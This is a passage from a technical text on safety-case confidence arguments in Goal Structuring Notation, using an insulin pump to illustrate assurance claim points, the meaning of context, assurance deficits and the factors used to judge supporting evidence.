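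Finally, a large safety argument may contain too many assertions for engineers to cover them all. The 2011 paper recommends prioritising the assertions behind the most important reductions in risk, and choosing carefully what to omit. Engineers who do this can no longer claim confidence in every assertion, and should explain why the others can go without a confidence argument. Selecting by importance alone can also miss problems like the Bluetooth one, which arises from a definition several levels down, where few people would look for a major reduction in risk. SCSC's later advice to include steps that are unusual or hard to justify is more likely to catch it.

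### Rushby's objection to claim points on inferences

Rushby would keep ACPs on evidence but remove those on inferences and context. Engineers already combine several items of evidence to support a claim, and he sees no difficulty in including claims about the quality of that evidence.

GSN already has an element, the justification, for the reason behind an inference. Rushby says that a justification provides a warrant, the rule that allows someone to move from premises to a conclusion. A confidence claim is a statement that may be true or false, and he considers it a mistake to equate the two. For the pump, "a device is adequately safe if every credible hazard is under control" is a warrant, while "experienced engineers reviewed the argument" is a confidence claim. The review might make a reader more confident, but it does not explain why the conclusion follows.

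GSN makes justifications optional, but Rushby would prefer engineers to write one for every step, because readers otherwise supply their own reasons and may supply different ones.

Rushby is right that engineers should state the warrant first. But a warrant can be mistaken, as it would be if the pump's five acceptable risks were unacceptable together, so engineers may need evidence for it. They cannot attach that evidence to a justification in GSN, because the notation allows only goals and strategies to have support beneath them. To defend a warrant, they therefore have to write it as a claim elsewhere and link to it. An ACP on an inference already provides something very close to this, so Rushby's objection is more useful as a guide to what the confidence argument should contain than as a reason to omit it.

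### What context means

Rushby's objection to ACPs on context depends on a proposal by Patrick Graydon, one of the four engineers behind the 2011 paper. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, discusses a drawing in which the claim "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" has the context "Control System Definition". He finds three things this might mean:

- The real system matches the definition. This is a claim, and someone has to check it.
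- The definition identifies which system the argument is about. This is a clarification, so it cannot be true or false.
- The definition is a document where readers can find more details. The effect on the argument is then unclear, since readers could look up anything in it.

He adds a complication from a discussion with Kelly. Claims lower in a GSN diagram inherit the context of the claims above them, but might inherit only the clarified meaning of the words, not everything in the document.

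GSN's rules forbid engineers from using context to support the truth of a claim, which excludes the first reading. Yet the assured safety argument depends on a very similar use of context. The pump's hazard list appears as context, and no claim in the safety argument states that the list is complete. Graydon concludes that engineers who attach the list must be implicitly claiming that it is the hazard list for this pump and that it has every property the argument needs.

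The ambiguity could be dangerous when several people share a review. In Graydon's example, one reviewer takes the hazard list to be a definition and sees nothing to check. Another, working on a lower part of the argument, takes it to be a claim and assumes a colleague has checked it. The system could then go into service with a significant hazard that nobody has dealt with.

Graydon proposes allowing context only for defining terms. Each context element would have the form "X: Y", and readers would interpret the argument as if Y replaced every occurrence of X. Engineers could not give a term two competing definitions in the same part of an argument, or define terms circularly. If a statement could be false, they would have to write it as a claim, an assumption or a justification. Graydon accepts that this would sometimes require more words.

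If engineers follow this rule, Rushby's objection is correct, because a definition cannot be right or wrong and so gives a confidence argument nothing to support. Graydon himself removes context from the overall confidence argument for the same reason, although he keeps inferences. But GSN's maintainers, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, did not adopt the restriction. Their 2021 translation of GSN into SACM allows context to be either a reference to a document or an axiomatic claim. Their example of an axiomatic claim names a project's contractors, and that claim could be false.

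### The pump's hazard list as a test

When Graydon redraws the pump's argument without the ACP on the hazard list, the doubt about whether the list is complete remains. The context now only defines "identified credible hazards" as those in the hazard log, and he adds a claim, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards", next to the claims about the five hazards. If all five are under control and there are no others, then all credible hazards are under control. Reviewers then only have to check that the five claims match the log, and he sees no need to write a confidence argument for this because they will obviously do it.

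The evidence for the new claim might be the records of a hazard identification workshop. An engineer could put an ACP on that evidence to show that the participants were competent and considered the right uses of the pump. Rushby would accept this ACP because it concerns evidence. His approach therefore passes the test, but only because someone has added the missing claim to the main argument. If engineers deleted the ACP and left the rest of the 2011 drawing unchanged, the safety case would no longer include the most important doubt about the pump.

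Graydon's new claim is about a document, so it breaks the 2011 admission rule. Engineers could avoid this by writing "The pump has no credible hazards other than these five". That claim is about the pump, so it can stay in the safety argument. Claims about how the engineers compiled the list would go in the confidence argument.

The definition of a commanded infusion is a harder case for Rushby. It really is a definition, so by his reasoning it should have no ACP, but its ambiguity causes the Bluetooth problem. Graydon recognises that a definition can be ambiguous even if it cannot be false, and asks reviewers to look for terms with more than one meaning. A reviewer who thought of Bluetooth would find the problem, and the engineers could reword the definition to settle whether an attacker's dose counts as commanded. They would still need somewhere to record why they chose that wording, so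 that whoever next adds a wireless feature to the pump knows to check it again.

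## Assurance deficits and how to find them

An assurance claim point (ACP) shows reviewers where to find the reasons for believing a step, but it doesn't help the engineer notice that the tests missed a case or that a definition is ambiguous. Such gaps are called assurance deficits, a term engineers have defined in two ways.

Hawkins and colleagues define an assurance deficit as any "knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence". Two years earlier, Menon, Hawkins and McDermid (2009) had defined it as engineers having less assurance in a claim than they need.

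Suppose the insulin pump's software has a routine that calculates each dose. The safety argument claims that this routine always returns a value, and the evidence is a set of tests that all finished normally. But nobody has done a control-flow analysis, in which engineers trace the possible paths through the code without running it. Some untested input might therefore send the routine into an infinite loop, so that it never returns a dose.

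Another routine on the same pump draws a graph of past doses, and nobody has analysed it either. The graph routine runs on a separate processor, so a frozen graph would annoy the patient but could not affect the insulin. The company requires only ordinary testing for this routine, and has done that testing. Both routines have an assurance deficit under the knowledge-gap definition, but only the dose routine has one under the shortfall definition, because the graph routine already has all the assurance it needs.

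The shortfall definition keeps the list of deficits short, but engineers can't apply it until they have decided how much assurance each claim needs. If they set that level too low, a deficit disappears from the list even though nobody has learned anything new about the software. If a later team moves the graph routine onto the dosing processor, the list would not record that nobody analysed the routine's loops.

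With the knowledge-gap definition, engineers record a gap before deciding whether it matters. The drawback is that they never run out of gaps. The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* treats deficits as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance, and accepts that there will always be some because nobody knows everything about a system and its environment. The knowledge-gap definition is therefore better for finding deficits, and the shortfall definition is more useful afterwards, for deciding which to work on.

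### Deficits, faults and counter-evidence

Engineers easily confuse "assurance deficit" with several other terms for things that can go wrong with a pump or the argument about it.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance deficit | Something engineers do not know that bears on an assertion | Nobody knows whether the dose routine can loop forever |
| Hazard | A condition of the system that can lead to harm | The pump delivers too little insulin |
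| Known fault | A defect that someone has found | The routine loops forever when the battery reading is zero |
| Counter-evidence | Information that a claim is false | An analysis report that traces this loop |
| Defeater | A stated reason for doubt | "The tests may have missed an input that causes an infinite loop" |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains with all the safeguards in place | The remaining chance that a frozen pump harms a patient, and how badly |

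A deficit is a gap in the engineers' knowledge rather than a fault in the pump, so it exists even if the dose routine is perfect. If an analysis reveals a loop, the engineers have closed the deficit, but they now know that the pump has a fault and the claim is false. (By the shortfall definition, the deficit would still be open, because the claim has even less assurance than before.) The analysis improves the engineers' estimate of the residual risk but does not change the risk itself, because the pump is the same.

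Hawkins and colleagues call deficits "blind spots", places where nobody has presented evidence. Evidence gathered there might support the claim or count against it. Engineers could search for counter-evidence forever, so a list of deficits is useful as a set of places to start. For the missing control-flow analysis, they would ask how likely the analysis would be to find an infinite loop. That would be much less likely in forty lines of code with two fixed-length loops than in thousands of lines with loops that wait for a sensor.

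Reviewers can also use numbers to separate missing evidence from evidence against a claim. In *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) use Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence. The reviewer divides a total belief of 1 among three possibilities: the evidence is sufficient, it is insufficient, or it could be either. In one of their examples, the shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. For the dose routine, the 0.2 might come from a report that a pump froze after passing its tests, and the 0.3 from the missing control-flow analysis. A single score of 0.5 would hide this difference. Doing the analysis could move much of the 0.3 to "sufficient" or "insufficient", while another hundred tests of the same kind might hardly change it.

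The concept closest to an assurance deficit is the defeater, which is a challenge to an argument. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes two kinds. A rebuttal is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a record of the failure that the claim rules out. An undercutting challenge attacks only the link between the claim and its support. For example, "The tests may have missed an input" undercuts the claim about the dose routine but doesn't rebut it, since the routine might still be sound. The deficit here is not knowing whether the tests missed an input, and the defeater is the sentence that states this doubt. A rebuttal based on a record of a frozen pump is also a defeater, but it rests on counter-evidence rather than a deficit.

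### Questioning each assertion as it is made

Hawkins and Kelly (2009) proposed that engineers look for deficits while they build the argument, by questioning each assertion as they make it. Kelly had already divided the building of an argument into six steps, which engineers repeat at each level of the diagram. For the dose routine, the questions might go as follows:

1. *State the claim.* "The dose routine always returns a value" sets no time limit. A routine that took an hour would satisfy it.
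2. *Define its terms.* The context is a listing of the source code. Does it match the version that the factory installs?
3. *Choose a strategy.* The engineers argue over types of input. Can the routine also fail in a way that has nothing to do with its input, for instance because another task takes over the processor?
4. *Define the basis of the strategy.* They attach a list of input types. Does it include a disconnected sensor?
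5. *Write the supporting claims.* There is one for normal readings and one for readings out of range. Who deals with a reading that changes halfway through the calculation?
6. *Cite the evidence.* The tests show that the routine finished every time it ran. What supports the word "always"?

The last question reveals the missing control-flow analysis, but the other five reveal gaps that the analysis would not fill. Asking the questions early also makes the answers easier to act on. An engineer can add a time limit to the claim in a minute at the first step, but adding one after testing might mean repeating the tests.

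The weakness of this approach is that the person asking the questions has usually just chosen the strategy and believes in it. Someone who had never thought about disconnected sensors would read the list of input types and see nothing missing.

### The common characteristics map

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried to make the search for assurance deficits depend less on one person's imagination. *Assurance Cases for Model-based Development of Medical Devices* (Ayoub, Kim and colleagues, 2012) describes a "common characteristics map", a diagram of the kinds of thing that need a confidence argument and how they depend on one another.

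The map came out of work on a patient-controlled analgesia pump, which lets a patient request doses of painkiller. The team called infusion pumps "deceptively simple". Between 2005 and 2009, these pumps were the subject of 87 recalls and 56,000 adverse event reports, of which 1% involved deaths and 34% serious injuries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had started developing a set of safety requirements and a model of a generic pump, and the team set out to build software from them and argue that it was safe.

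The team translated the FDA's model by hand into the language of UPPAAL, a tool that checks whether a model of a system can ever violate a stated property. They also translated the safety requirements by hand into properties for the tool to check. A second tool then generated C code from the verified model. The team wrote more code by hand to connect this to the pump's hardware and clock, compiled everything and compared the finished program's behaviour with the model's. An error could enter at any of these stages, including the model checking and the final comparison.

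To use the map, an engineer takes an item of context or evidence from the safety argument and finds its type on the map, which shows what items of that type depend on. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) describes the map as a checklist with recursive dependencies, and gives the example of a "process result", for which one source of uncertainty is the use of a language. The UPPAAL result would count as a process result, so an engineer would consider whether UPPAAL's language can express everything in the FDA's model, and then whether the tool is reliable and the translation faithful. People made the translation from a document, so the engineer would repeat the procedure for the translation.

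Ayoub and colleagues call this "unrolling" the map. The unrolled map has almost the same shape as a confidence argument, so engineers can convert one into the other. To find the deficits, they look for branches that do not end in evidence. For example, there is a deficit if the branch about the translation ends with "the translation is faithful" and there is no record that anyone checked it.

The method's main advantage is that almost anyone can do this last check. But the evidence at the end of a branch may be weak. For the dose routine, an engineer would start from the test report and unroll branches for the testers, the test equipment and the software version. All of these branches could end in good evidence, such as training records, calibration certificates and a version log. The engineer would then find no deficit, even though the tests could not rule out an infinite loop.

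The reason is that these branches all concern trustworthiness, for which the team developed the map, remarking only that appropriateness is similar. The missing control-flow analysis is a problem of appropriateness, because the testers did their work properly but testing of this kind can't establish that a routine *always* returns a value. The procedure also starts from items already in the argument, so the engineer has no starting point for finding an analysis that nobody did. Size is another difficulty, and *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* warns that such approaches can lead to complex confidence arguments.

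The same project also revealed deficits, almost as a by-product, when the team tried to turn the safety requirements into exact properties (Lee and Sokolsky 2013, *Understanding Evidence*). The team could formalise and verify some requirements. Others, such as one about recalculating an "amount remaining", were at a different level of detail from the model. The team could not formalise "Flow rate shall be programmable", but people could check it informally. A requirement for "a clear indication" needed clarification before anyone could check it at all.

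Lee and Sokolsky treat such failures as negative evidence, in some cases about the choice of model and in others about how the requirements were written. An engineer working through a checklist might easily have missed the phrase "a clear indication", because it seems unproblematic until someone has to define it.

### Hawkins's search for ways the system may be unsafe

The engineers who prepared the Nimrod's safety case expected to find that the aircraft was safe. A team with that expectation can question every assertion and still accept the answers too easily, because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Hawkins designed a method to counter this bias and two related habits: writing the safety case after the design is finished, and treating it as paperwork.

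His method has six stages. Engineers build one level of the safety argument using Kelly's six steps (stage 1). They then treat that level as a proposal that may be wrong and look for challenges to it themselves, instead of leaving this to reviewers (stage 2). They decide how to deal with each challenge (stage 3) and carry out those decisions (stage 4) before starting on the next level. Independent reviewers examine the case when it is ready, perhaps several times (stage 5), and the engineers update it as the system or its operation changes (stage 6).

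Hawkins illustrates the method with an infusion pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. After drawing one level of the argument, he finds five challenges.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | A confidence argument about the authors' experience, the reviews and the control of documents |
| A user may modify the pump | Rebuttal: the development team's tests show that the pump is tamper-proof |
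| People may not use the pump as the user's guide describes | An operational argument about training, checks and audits |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | A confidence argument about how the team identified hazards, and a way for users to report new ones |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which are not in the log | A new entry in the log and a new claim in the safety argument |

Only the last challenge is based on counter-evidence. The others are possibilities, which Hawkins wants engineers to record even when there is no evidence for them yet. He limits this to significant challenges to keep the work manageable, and accepts that engineers will find none at some levels.

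The answers can raise new doubts. In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues only tolerated the possibility of tampering. The 2025 example dismisses it based on tests, but testers can only try the kinds of tampering they think of. Adding the allergic reaction to the hazard log is also not enough. If the team overlooked a hazard already known from earlier pumps, its method of identifying hazards is in doubt, and the confidence argument for the log has to address that doubt.

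Developers who must challenge their own arguments may still judge them leniently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as a deficiency to look for, and suggests building a counter-case to try to refute the claim. Ayoub, Chang and their colleagues similarly want reviewers to try to show that an argument is insufficient, but they warn that this can create the opposite bias, so they ask reviewers to judge both sufficiency and insufficiency. Hawkins's worked example of a pump shows how to apply his method, but it can't show whether teams that use the method find more deficits than teams that don't.

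### Four ways to respond

Once engineers have found a deficit, they can respond in four ways, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

**Engineers can change the design.** The 2011 example is a hardware backup, for cases where it is impractical to show that software has the properties it needs. For the dose routine, the engineers could add a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that restarts the software if it stops responding. They still wouldn't know whether the routine can loop forever, but the patient's safety would depend less on the answer. The timer also raises new questions, such as whether the pump could deliver the whole dose again if the software restarted partway through it.

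**They can change how people use the system**, for instance by limiting the conditions of use. The manufacturer could supply the pump only to hospital wards where a nurse checks it every hour. According to the University of York guidance, engineers can relax such restrictions as they learn more from operation. For example, a year on the wards without a pump freezing might justify a trial at home.

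**They can change the safety argument** by adding an independent source of evidence. For example, they could use the control-flow analysis alongside the tests to support the claim that the routine always returns a value. They could also rewrite the argument to rely on a fixed limit on how many times each loop can repeat, which is much easier to check than a loop with no limit.

**They can add evidence to the confidence argument.** The 2011 example is increasing the coverage of the software tests. Testers could run every loop in the dose routine with extreme and missing readings. The tests would then support the claim better, but for most routines no practical number of tests would cover every input.

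The York guidance combines the two kinds of new evidence into one option and adds a fourth, accepting the risk that comes with the deficit. Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptance as a separate judgement, with its own criteria, about whatever remains after the other responses.

### What to write in the register

Engineers need to keep a record of deficits, often called a register, so that the next team doesn't have to find them again. An entry such as "insufficient testing" is almost useless, because nobody can tell which claim it affects or whether the deficit has been resolved. An entry for the dose routine might contain the following.

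| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Assertion in doubt | The test results are enough to show that the dose routine always returns a value (ACP on the arrow to the test report) |
| What is unknown | Whether any input can send the routine into an infinite loop |
| Where it applies | Version 4.2 of the pump software |
| How it came to light | An engineer questioned the word "always" when citing the tests |
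| Consequence if the assertion is false | The pump stops and the patient gets too little insulin |
| Possible counter-evidence | A loop with no exit; a report of a frozen pump |
| Other claims affected | The self-checks run on the same processor, so they would stop too |
| Response and owner | Watchdog timer fitted; the software lead will complete a control-flow analysis before release |
| What remains unknown | Whether a restart can repeat a dose |
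| Decision | Who accepted the remainder, when and why |
| When to reopen | Someone changes the routine or the compiler, or a user reports a frozen pump |

The field for other claims matters because one deficit can undermine the reasons for tolerating another. Hawkins and colleagues tolerate doubts about tampering because of the pump's self-checks. Those checks stop if the software freezes, but an engineer who reads only the entry on tampering would not know that.

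Closed entries are worth keeping too. Hawkins sees great value in preserving the history of each challenge and its answer, because it shows readers that someone considered the problem and explains why the argument has its present form. He would leave this history out of the main diagram and put it in a view that readers can switch on.

### Gaps nobody has thought of

In the 2011 proposal, a confidence argument has to support three claims about each assertion: there are grounds for believing it, its deficits "have been identified", and the remaining deficits are acceptable. Engineers can support the first claim by pointing to evidence and the third by pointing to a list of deficits. They can't support the second in the same way, because it requires the list to be complete, and they would already have added any deficit they knew was missing.

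Even better methods can still miss deficits. An engineer who uses the common characteristics map will find only the kinds of dependency that its designers included. According to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), existing ways of representing safety cases may not capture every category of assurance deficit, so techniques for finding and handling deficits may miss some categories too. There is also a regress, because "the deficits have been identified" is itself an assertion, with its own deficits that someone would have to identify.

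Elsewhere in the paper, Hawkins and colleagues ask only that engineers identify deficits "as completely as practicable". Engineers can support this weaker claim by showing that competent people questioned every assertion using a checklist suited to the type of evidence, that outsiders tried to refute the argument, and that the team recorded and followed up the findings. A reader can use this evidence about the search to judge how surprising a missed deficit would be.

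Two teams could also search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 deficits, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the deficits, then its 15 are 60% of the total, which makes the total 25. The two teams have found 23 between them, so about two are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, and software inspectors have used the method to estimate undiscovered faults. But it assumes that the teams work independently and that every deficit is equally easy to find. The counts don't reflect deficits that neither team could imagine, so the estimate will be too low when such deficits exist, which is the case that matters most.

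Some unknown gaps become apparent after the system enters service, so Hawkins's response to the incomplete hazard log includes a process for reporting new hazards and an argument that users know about the process and have the tools to make a report. He also notes that engineers can design an effective monitor only if they know what it should monitor. A form on which patients can report anything strange is less precise than a sensor, but it can capture problems that no one anticipated. With this approach, however, a patient may be injured before anyone notices the gap.

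Engineers can rely less on the list by choosing safeguards that work whatever the cause of a failure. The watchdog timer would restart a pump that froze because of an infinite loop, a corrupted memory chip or something nobody had considered, but it would not catch a routine that promptly returned the wrong dose.

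## What a confidence argument has to show

Once engineers have searched a safety argument for deficits and dealt with as many as they can, they still have to persuade a reader to believe each step. Hawkins and colleagues assume that this reader is sceptical. They offer two patterns, one for inferences and one for evidence. A pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks that engineers fill in for their own system, as in "{assurance deficit} is acceptable".

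### The pattern for an inference

The top claim in this pattern is that there is sufficient confidence in the inference. The three claims below it, which every assertion needs, cover the support for the assertion, the search for its assurance deficits and whether the remaining deficits are acceptable.

Consider the insulin pump's main inference, from five controlled hazards to an adequately safe pump. It would fail if a safeguard against one hazard caused another. The cut-off prevents an overdose by stopping the insulin, so if it triggers too easily, the patient gets too little. An engineer might fill in the pattern as follows:

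1. There is credible support for the inference. Arguing over hazards is standard practice, and a second team has checked how each safeguard affects the other four hazards.
2. Engineers have identified the deficits. A record of the search shows who questioned the inference and what they found. One finding is that nobody knows how often the cut-off will trigger when it shouldn't.
3. The remaining deficits are acceptable. The engineer gives reasons for tolerating the doubt about the cut-off, and separate reasons for each of the others.

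The second team's work needs support too, and this could go on forever, since the team's competence depends on its training and the training depends on the trainer. Hawkins and colleagues let engineers stop when "no reasonable observer would deny" that the document they cite is positive evidence for the claim. This is a low bar, because even one passed test is positive evidence that the pump's dose routine always returns a value. Engineers can use the rule to decide where a line of support ends, but not whether the support is strong enough, which depends mostly on the third claim.

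### Two grounds for accepting a deficit

An engineer can defend a remaining deficit on two grounds. The first is that filling the gap in knowledge would probably not reveal significant counter-evidence. The second is that the safety argument is not very sensitive to the deficit, so it would still hold even if such evidence existed.

For the cut-off, the engineer might argue that counter-evidence is unlikely because an earlier pump with the same cut-off ran for years and its logs contain no false triggers. The engineer might also point out that the pump sounds an alarm whenever it cuts off and that blood sugar usually takes hours to rise dangerously. The patient would therefore usually have time to inject insulin by hand, which makes the argument less sensitive to the deficit.

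In the pattern's diagram, the two grounds are labelled "at least 1-of-2". One can be enough because a deficit does damage only if the bad news exists and the safety argument depends on its not existing, and ruling out either condition prevents the damage.

Engineers can rarely rule out either one completely. Let *p* be the probability that the bad news exists, and *s* the probability that the pump is unacceptably dangerous if it does. The probability that the deficit conceals a dangerous pump is then *p* × *s*. If *p* is 1% and the safety argument depends entirely on the point, so that *s* is 100%, the result is 1%. It is also 1% if *p* and *s* are both 10%. An engineer who relies on only one ground has to assume that the other probability is 100%, and so needs a much stronger case on that ground than an engineer who can argue both.

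The text that accompanies the drawing lists both grounds as things to show for each deficit, and doesn't mention that one might be enough. One is logically enough, as the drawing shows, but showing both is safer. Both *p* and *s* are usually expert guesses, and an engineer who has defended both is less exposed if one is wrong.

The counter-evidence ground is easy to misread. Defence Standard 00-56 uses the term for evidence "discovered with the potential to undermine a previously accepted argument". The pattern, however, is about counter-evidence that may exist without anyone having discovered it. An engineer who shows only that nobody has found any has shown less than the pattern requires, unless somebody looked. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, accordingly expect managers who review a safety argument to see evidence of a search for counter-evidence.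 (The SoBP is a "Standard of Best Practice" that the Ministry of Defence commissioned to help developers apply 00-56 to software.)

Menon and colleagues also suggest learning from similar projects. If another project found counter-evidence in the same area, the harm to that project's safety indicates how much the deficit might matter here. The same records can give a rough value for *p*. Suppose a company has analysed the control flow of 40 routines like the dose routine and found infinite loops in two. Then 5% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the unanalysed routine has one.

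For the other ground, their guidance gives a two-stage test of a deficit's impact. Engineers first judge how important the claim is to the whole safety argument. A claim is more important if it concerns a component that provides much of the risk reduction. Engineers then judge how much the deficit reduces confidence in that claim. The missing analysis of the dose routine scores high at both stages. A lost calibration certificate for one of twenty test rigs concerns the same important claim but barely reduces confidence in it. A missing analysis of the routine that draws graphs seriously reduces confidence in a claim that hardly matters.

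The first stage also explains how a design change, such as the watchdog timer, can make a deficit acceptable by reducing the importance of the claim in doubt.

### Two arguments for each item of evidence

To defend an item of evidence, engineers go through the three claims twice, once for its trustworthiness and once for its appropriateness, so a single test report needs six claims. Hawkins and colleagues' drawing mistakenly uses the same wording for the claim about credible support in both halves, which could mislead someone who copied it. For a test report, the engineer would need two different claims, such as "the testers followed the procedure" and "tests of this kind would reveal the fault". SCSC later drew the two halves as separate patterns.

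Evidence can be trustworthy without being appropriate. Suppose the safety argument contains the claim that the pump never delivers more than 5 units of insulin in an hour. Skilled testers set thirty pumps to deliver one unit an hour, run them for a day, weigh the insulin on calibrated scales and find that every pump delivered almost exactly 24 units. An auditor could find nothing wrong with how they ran the test. But a pump that jammed for six hours and then delivered the six missed units at once would break the limit and still pass, because the testers measured the total for the day and not the amount delivered in each hour.

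The opposite happened at Sellafield, a nuclear site in the north of England, where British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made fuel pellets from uranium and plutonium for Japanese reactors. Workers were supposed to measure the diameters of pellets as a second check, an appropriate way to support a claim about diameter. But *BNFL starts again*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reported that someone had copied the measurements from a previous batch. Government inspectors couldn't establish a motive but, according to the article, thought that the tedium of the job, the poor design of the plant and the ease of manipulating the computer log had all contributed.

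The inspectors still concluded that the fuel was safe, because an automated system had already measured every pellet. In the pattern's terms, they accepted the deficit because the case for the fuel's safety was not sensitive to it. They could hardly have argued that counter-evidence was unlikely, since they had found the false records. But their conclusion depends heavily on the automated system, and the main purpose of a second check is to catch mistakes made by the first.

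False records also cast doubt on other records from the same people. An early investigation found that the fuel already shipped to Japan had passed all the correct checks, but by May 2000 a minister had told Parliament that four of the affected fuel assemblies were in Japan (Hansard, 2000). The Japanese customer postponed its use of the fuel and planned to inspect more of BNFL's work. Its engineers might have agreed that the pellets were the right size and still wanted to know which other records were false.

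Hawkins and colleagues observe that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue than appropriateness, and include both explicitly so that engineers pay attention to both. Trustworthiness is probably easier because projects produce a lot of paperwork about it, such as signed procedures and calibration certificates. To judge appropriateness, an engineer has to work out what the claim means and imagine a pump that would pass the test but still violate the claim, so an engineer short of time will be tempted to write mostly about trustworthiness.

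### The pump's design document

Hawkins and colleagues work through part of the pattern for the document that describes the pump's design. The document is context rather than evidence, but it can fail in the same two ways, so they adapt the evidence pattern to it and consider three deficits.

The first is that the word processor may have corrupted the document. They argue that counter-evidence is unlikely because there are no field reports of deficiencies in the program. Taken literally, this can't be true of any commercial word processor. A more careful claim would be that nobody has reported the program silently changing a document's contents. That would be fairly good evidence, because many people use such programs and some of them would notice and complain.

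They also argue that the safety argument is not sensitive to corruption, since engineers test and analyse the pump as built and would notice if it differed from the document. This is true of some errors. If the document lost a decimal point and gave the maximum dose as 25 units instead of 2.5, a tester who compared it with the pump would see the difference. But nobody would notice a corrupted list of the plastics in the casing unless they also tested the plastics. The engineer therefore has to say which tests would reveal which errors.

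The second deficit is that the safety case may refer to the wrong version of the document. Hawkins and colleagues do not develop this one, and neither ground suits it well. Tests of the real pump might reveal the mistake, but not if the testers took their expected results from the same outdated version. The sensible response is to compare the version number with the release record, which takes a few minutes and removes the deficit. In its version of the example, SCSC addresses the deficit with evidence that the company has an effective system for controlling versions.

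SCSC also replaces the word processor with a commercial modelling tool, and adds the possibility that an inexperienced engineer made mistakes in the design document. Independent reviewers check the engineer's work, and people inspect the tool's output by hand. Both are searches for counter-evidence. If competent people look for errors in this document and find none, that is better evidence than a lack of complaints from people who used the tool for something else.

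The third deficit is the possibility that patients alter their pumps. Hawkins and colleagues tolerate it on both grounds. They judge counter-evidence unlikely because nobody has reported tampering and patients are "generally considered responsible", and they judge sensitivity low because the pump checks itself.

### What a lack of reports is worth

The value of "no reports of tampering" depends on how likely the company would be to hear about tampering if it happened. Suppose an engineer begins by thinking that there is a 20% chance that some patients alter their pumps. Technicians inspect every pump once a year, and if there were alterations, they would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. After a year without any reports, the chance that patients are altering pumps is

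(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%.

Now suppose there are no inspections, and the company relies on patients to own up. Few would, especially if an alteration voids the warranty. If the company had only a 10% chance of hearing about tampering, a year of silence would leave the probability at

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

The engineer could write the same sentence in the confidence argument in both cases, but in the second it gives almost no evidence. Hawkins and colleagues don't describe inspections or any other way of detecting tampering, so their claim is weak evidence as it stands. It would be weaker still for a new pump, because engineers write the first safety case before the pump goes on sale. No patient could have tampered with it by then, so any lack of reports must come from earlier models.

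The claim that patients are responsible doesn't help much either. A responsible patient might alter a pump for what seems like a good reason, such as to muffle an alarm that wakes the baby or to replace a broken battery cover with a homemade one.

The company could easily get better evidence by having technicians examine 300 pumps chosen at random from those in use. If they found no alterations, the company could claim with 95% confidence that patients had altered fewer than 1% of its pumps. (If 1% were altered, the chance of finding none among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) The company would also know what the technicians had looked for, which it can't learn from a lack of reports.

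Without such evidence, the engineer has to rely on the pump's self-checks. The pattern allows this because one ground can be enough, but the checks must then be good enough on their own. A claim of "high probability" needs a figure, or at least some tests, to support it. The tests should include alterations that affect the checks themselves, because a patient who muffles the alarm has disabled what was meant to reveal the tampering.

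### Seven factors for judging support

Hawkins and colleagues leave a blank in each half of the evidence pattern for engineers to fill in the "attributes" of trustworthiness or appropriateness. In 2009, Menon, Hawkins and McDermid had already named seven factors that affect how well a claim is supported, and these can serve as a checklist.

| Factor | What engineers judge | Example of a weakness in the pump's evidence |
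|---|---|---|
| Replicability | How easily someone could produce the evidence again | An expert's opinion, with no record of the reasoning |
| Trustworthiness | How likely the evidence is to be free from error | Results that someone copied out by hand |
| Scope | Which aspects of the claim the support deals with | Tests of how much insulin the pump delivers but not when |
| Coverage | How much of the claim the support reaches | Tests in two of the three delivery modes |
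| User-defined importance | How much weight each part of the support should have | Thorough tests of priming, but few of mealtime doses |
| Independence | How far separate items avoid common sources of error | Tests and analysis that both use the same faulty specification |
| Reinforcement | How far items about the same point strengthen one another | A single test result with nothing else to confirm it |

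Replicability affects trustworthiness, because a result that others can reproduce is less likely to be mistaken or made up. Scope, coverage and importance mostly affect appropriateness. Independence and reinforcement involve several items of evidence together, so an engineer who fills in the pattern for one report at a time could easily miss them.

A confidence argument has to address the importance of what the support covers, as well as how much it covers. Menon, Hawkins and McDermid give the example of a system with ten operating modes, where the support for a claim covers seven. The modes may not matter equally, so the claim is not necessarily 70% supported. The gap may be minor if the three missing modes are for cleaning and storage, but if one of them is the emergency mode, support for the seven covered modes may give little confidence in the claim.

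Adding evidence doesn't necessarily fill the gap. *Software Safety Arguments*, an earlier York paper by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, uses relevance, coverage and independence to judge evidence. It points out that two items that each cover 50% of a claim may not cover 100% together, because they may cover the same half. Two reports that each cover seven of the ten modes must overlap on at least four, and together could cover anywhere from seven to all ten. Engineers can find out how many are covered only by listing the modes and marking which report covers which.

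Menon, Hawkins and McDermid also warn against double counting. If both reports cover the same seven modes, the second may reinforce the first but adds no coverage, so an engineer who credited it for both reinforcement and coverage would be counting it twice. Even the reinforcement is doubtful if both teams worked from the same data. An engineer might also count a weakness twice, by marking the evidence down for coverage because it omits the emergency mode and again for scope because it doesn't deal with emergencies.

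Weaver and colleagues distinguish two kinds of independence that help with such judgements. Items are conceptually independent if they use different theories, as when one team runs the program and another analyses the code without running it. They are mechanistically independent if they apply the same theory in different ways, for example by testing the same software on a desktop computer and on the pump's processor. Conceptual independence is generally more valuable because two sets of tests can share the limitations of testing.

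### Why process evidence belongs here

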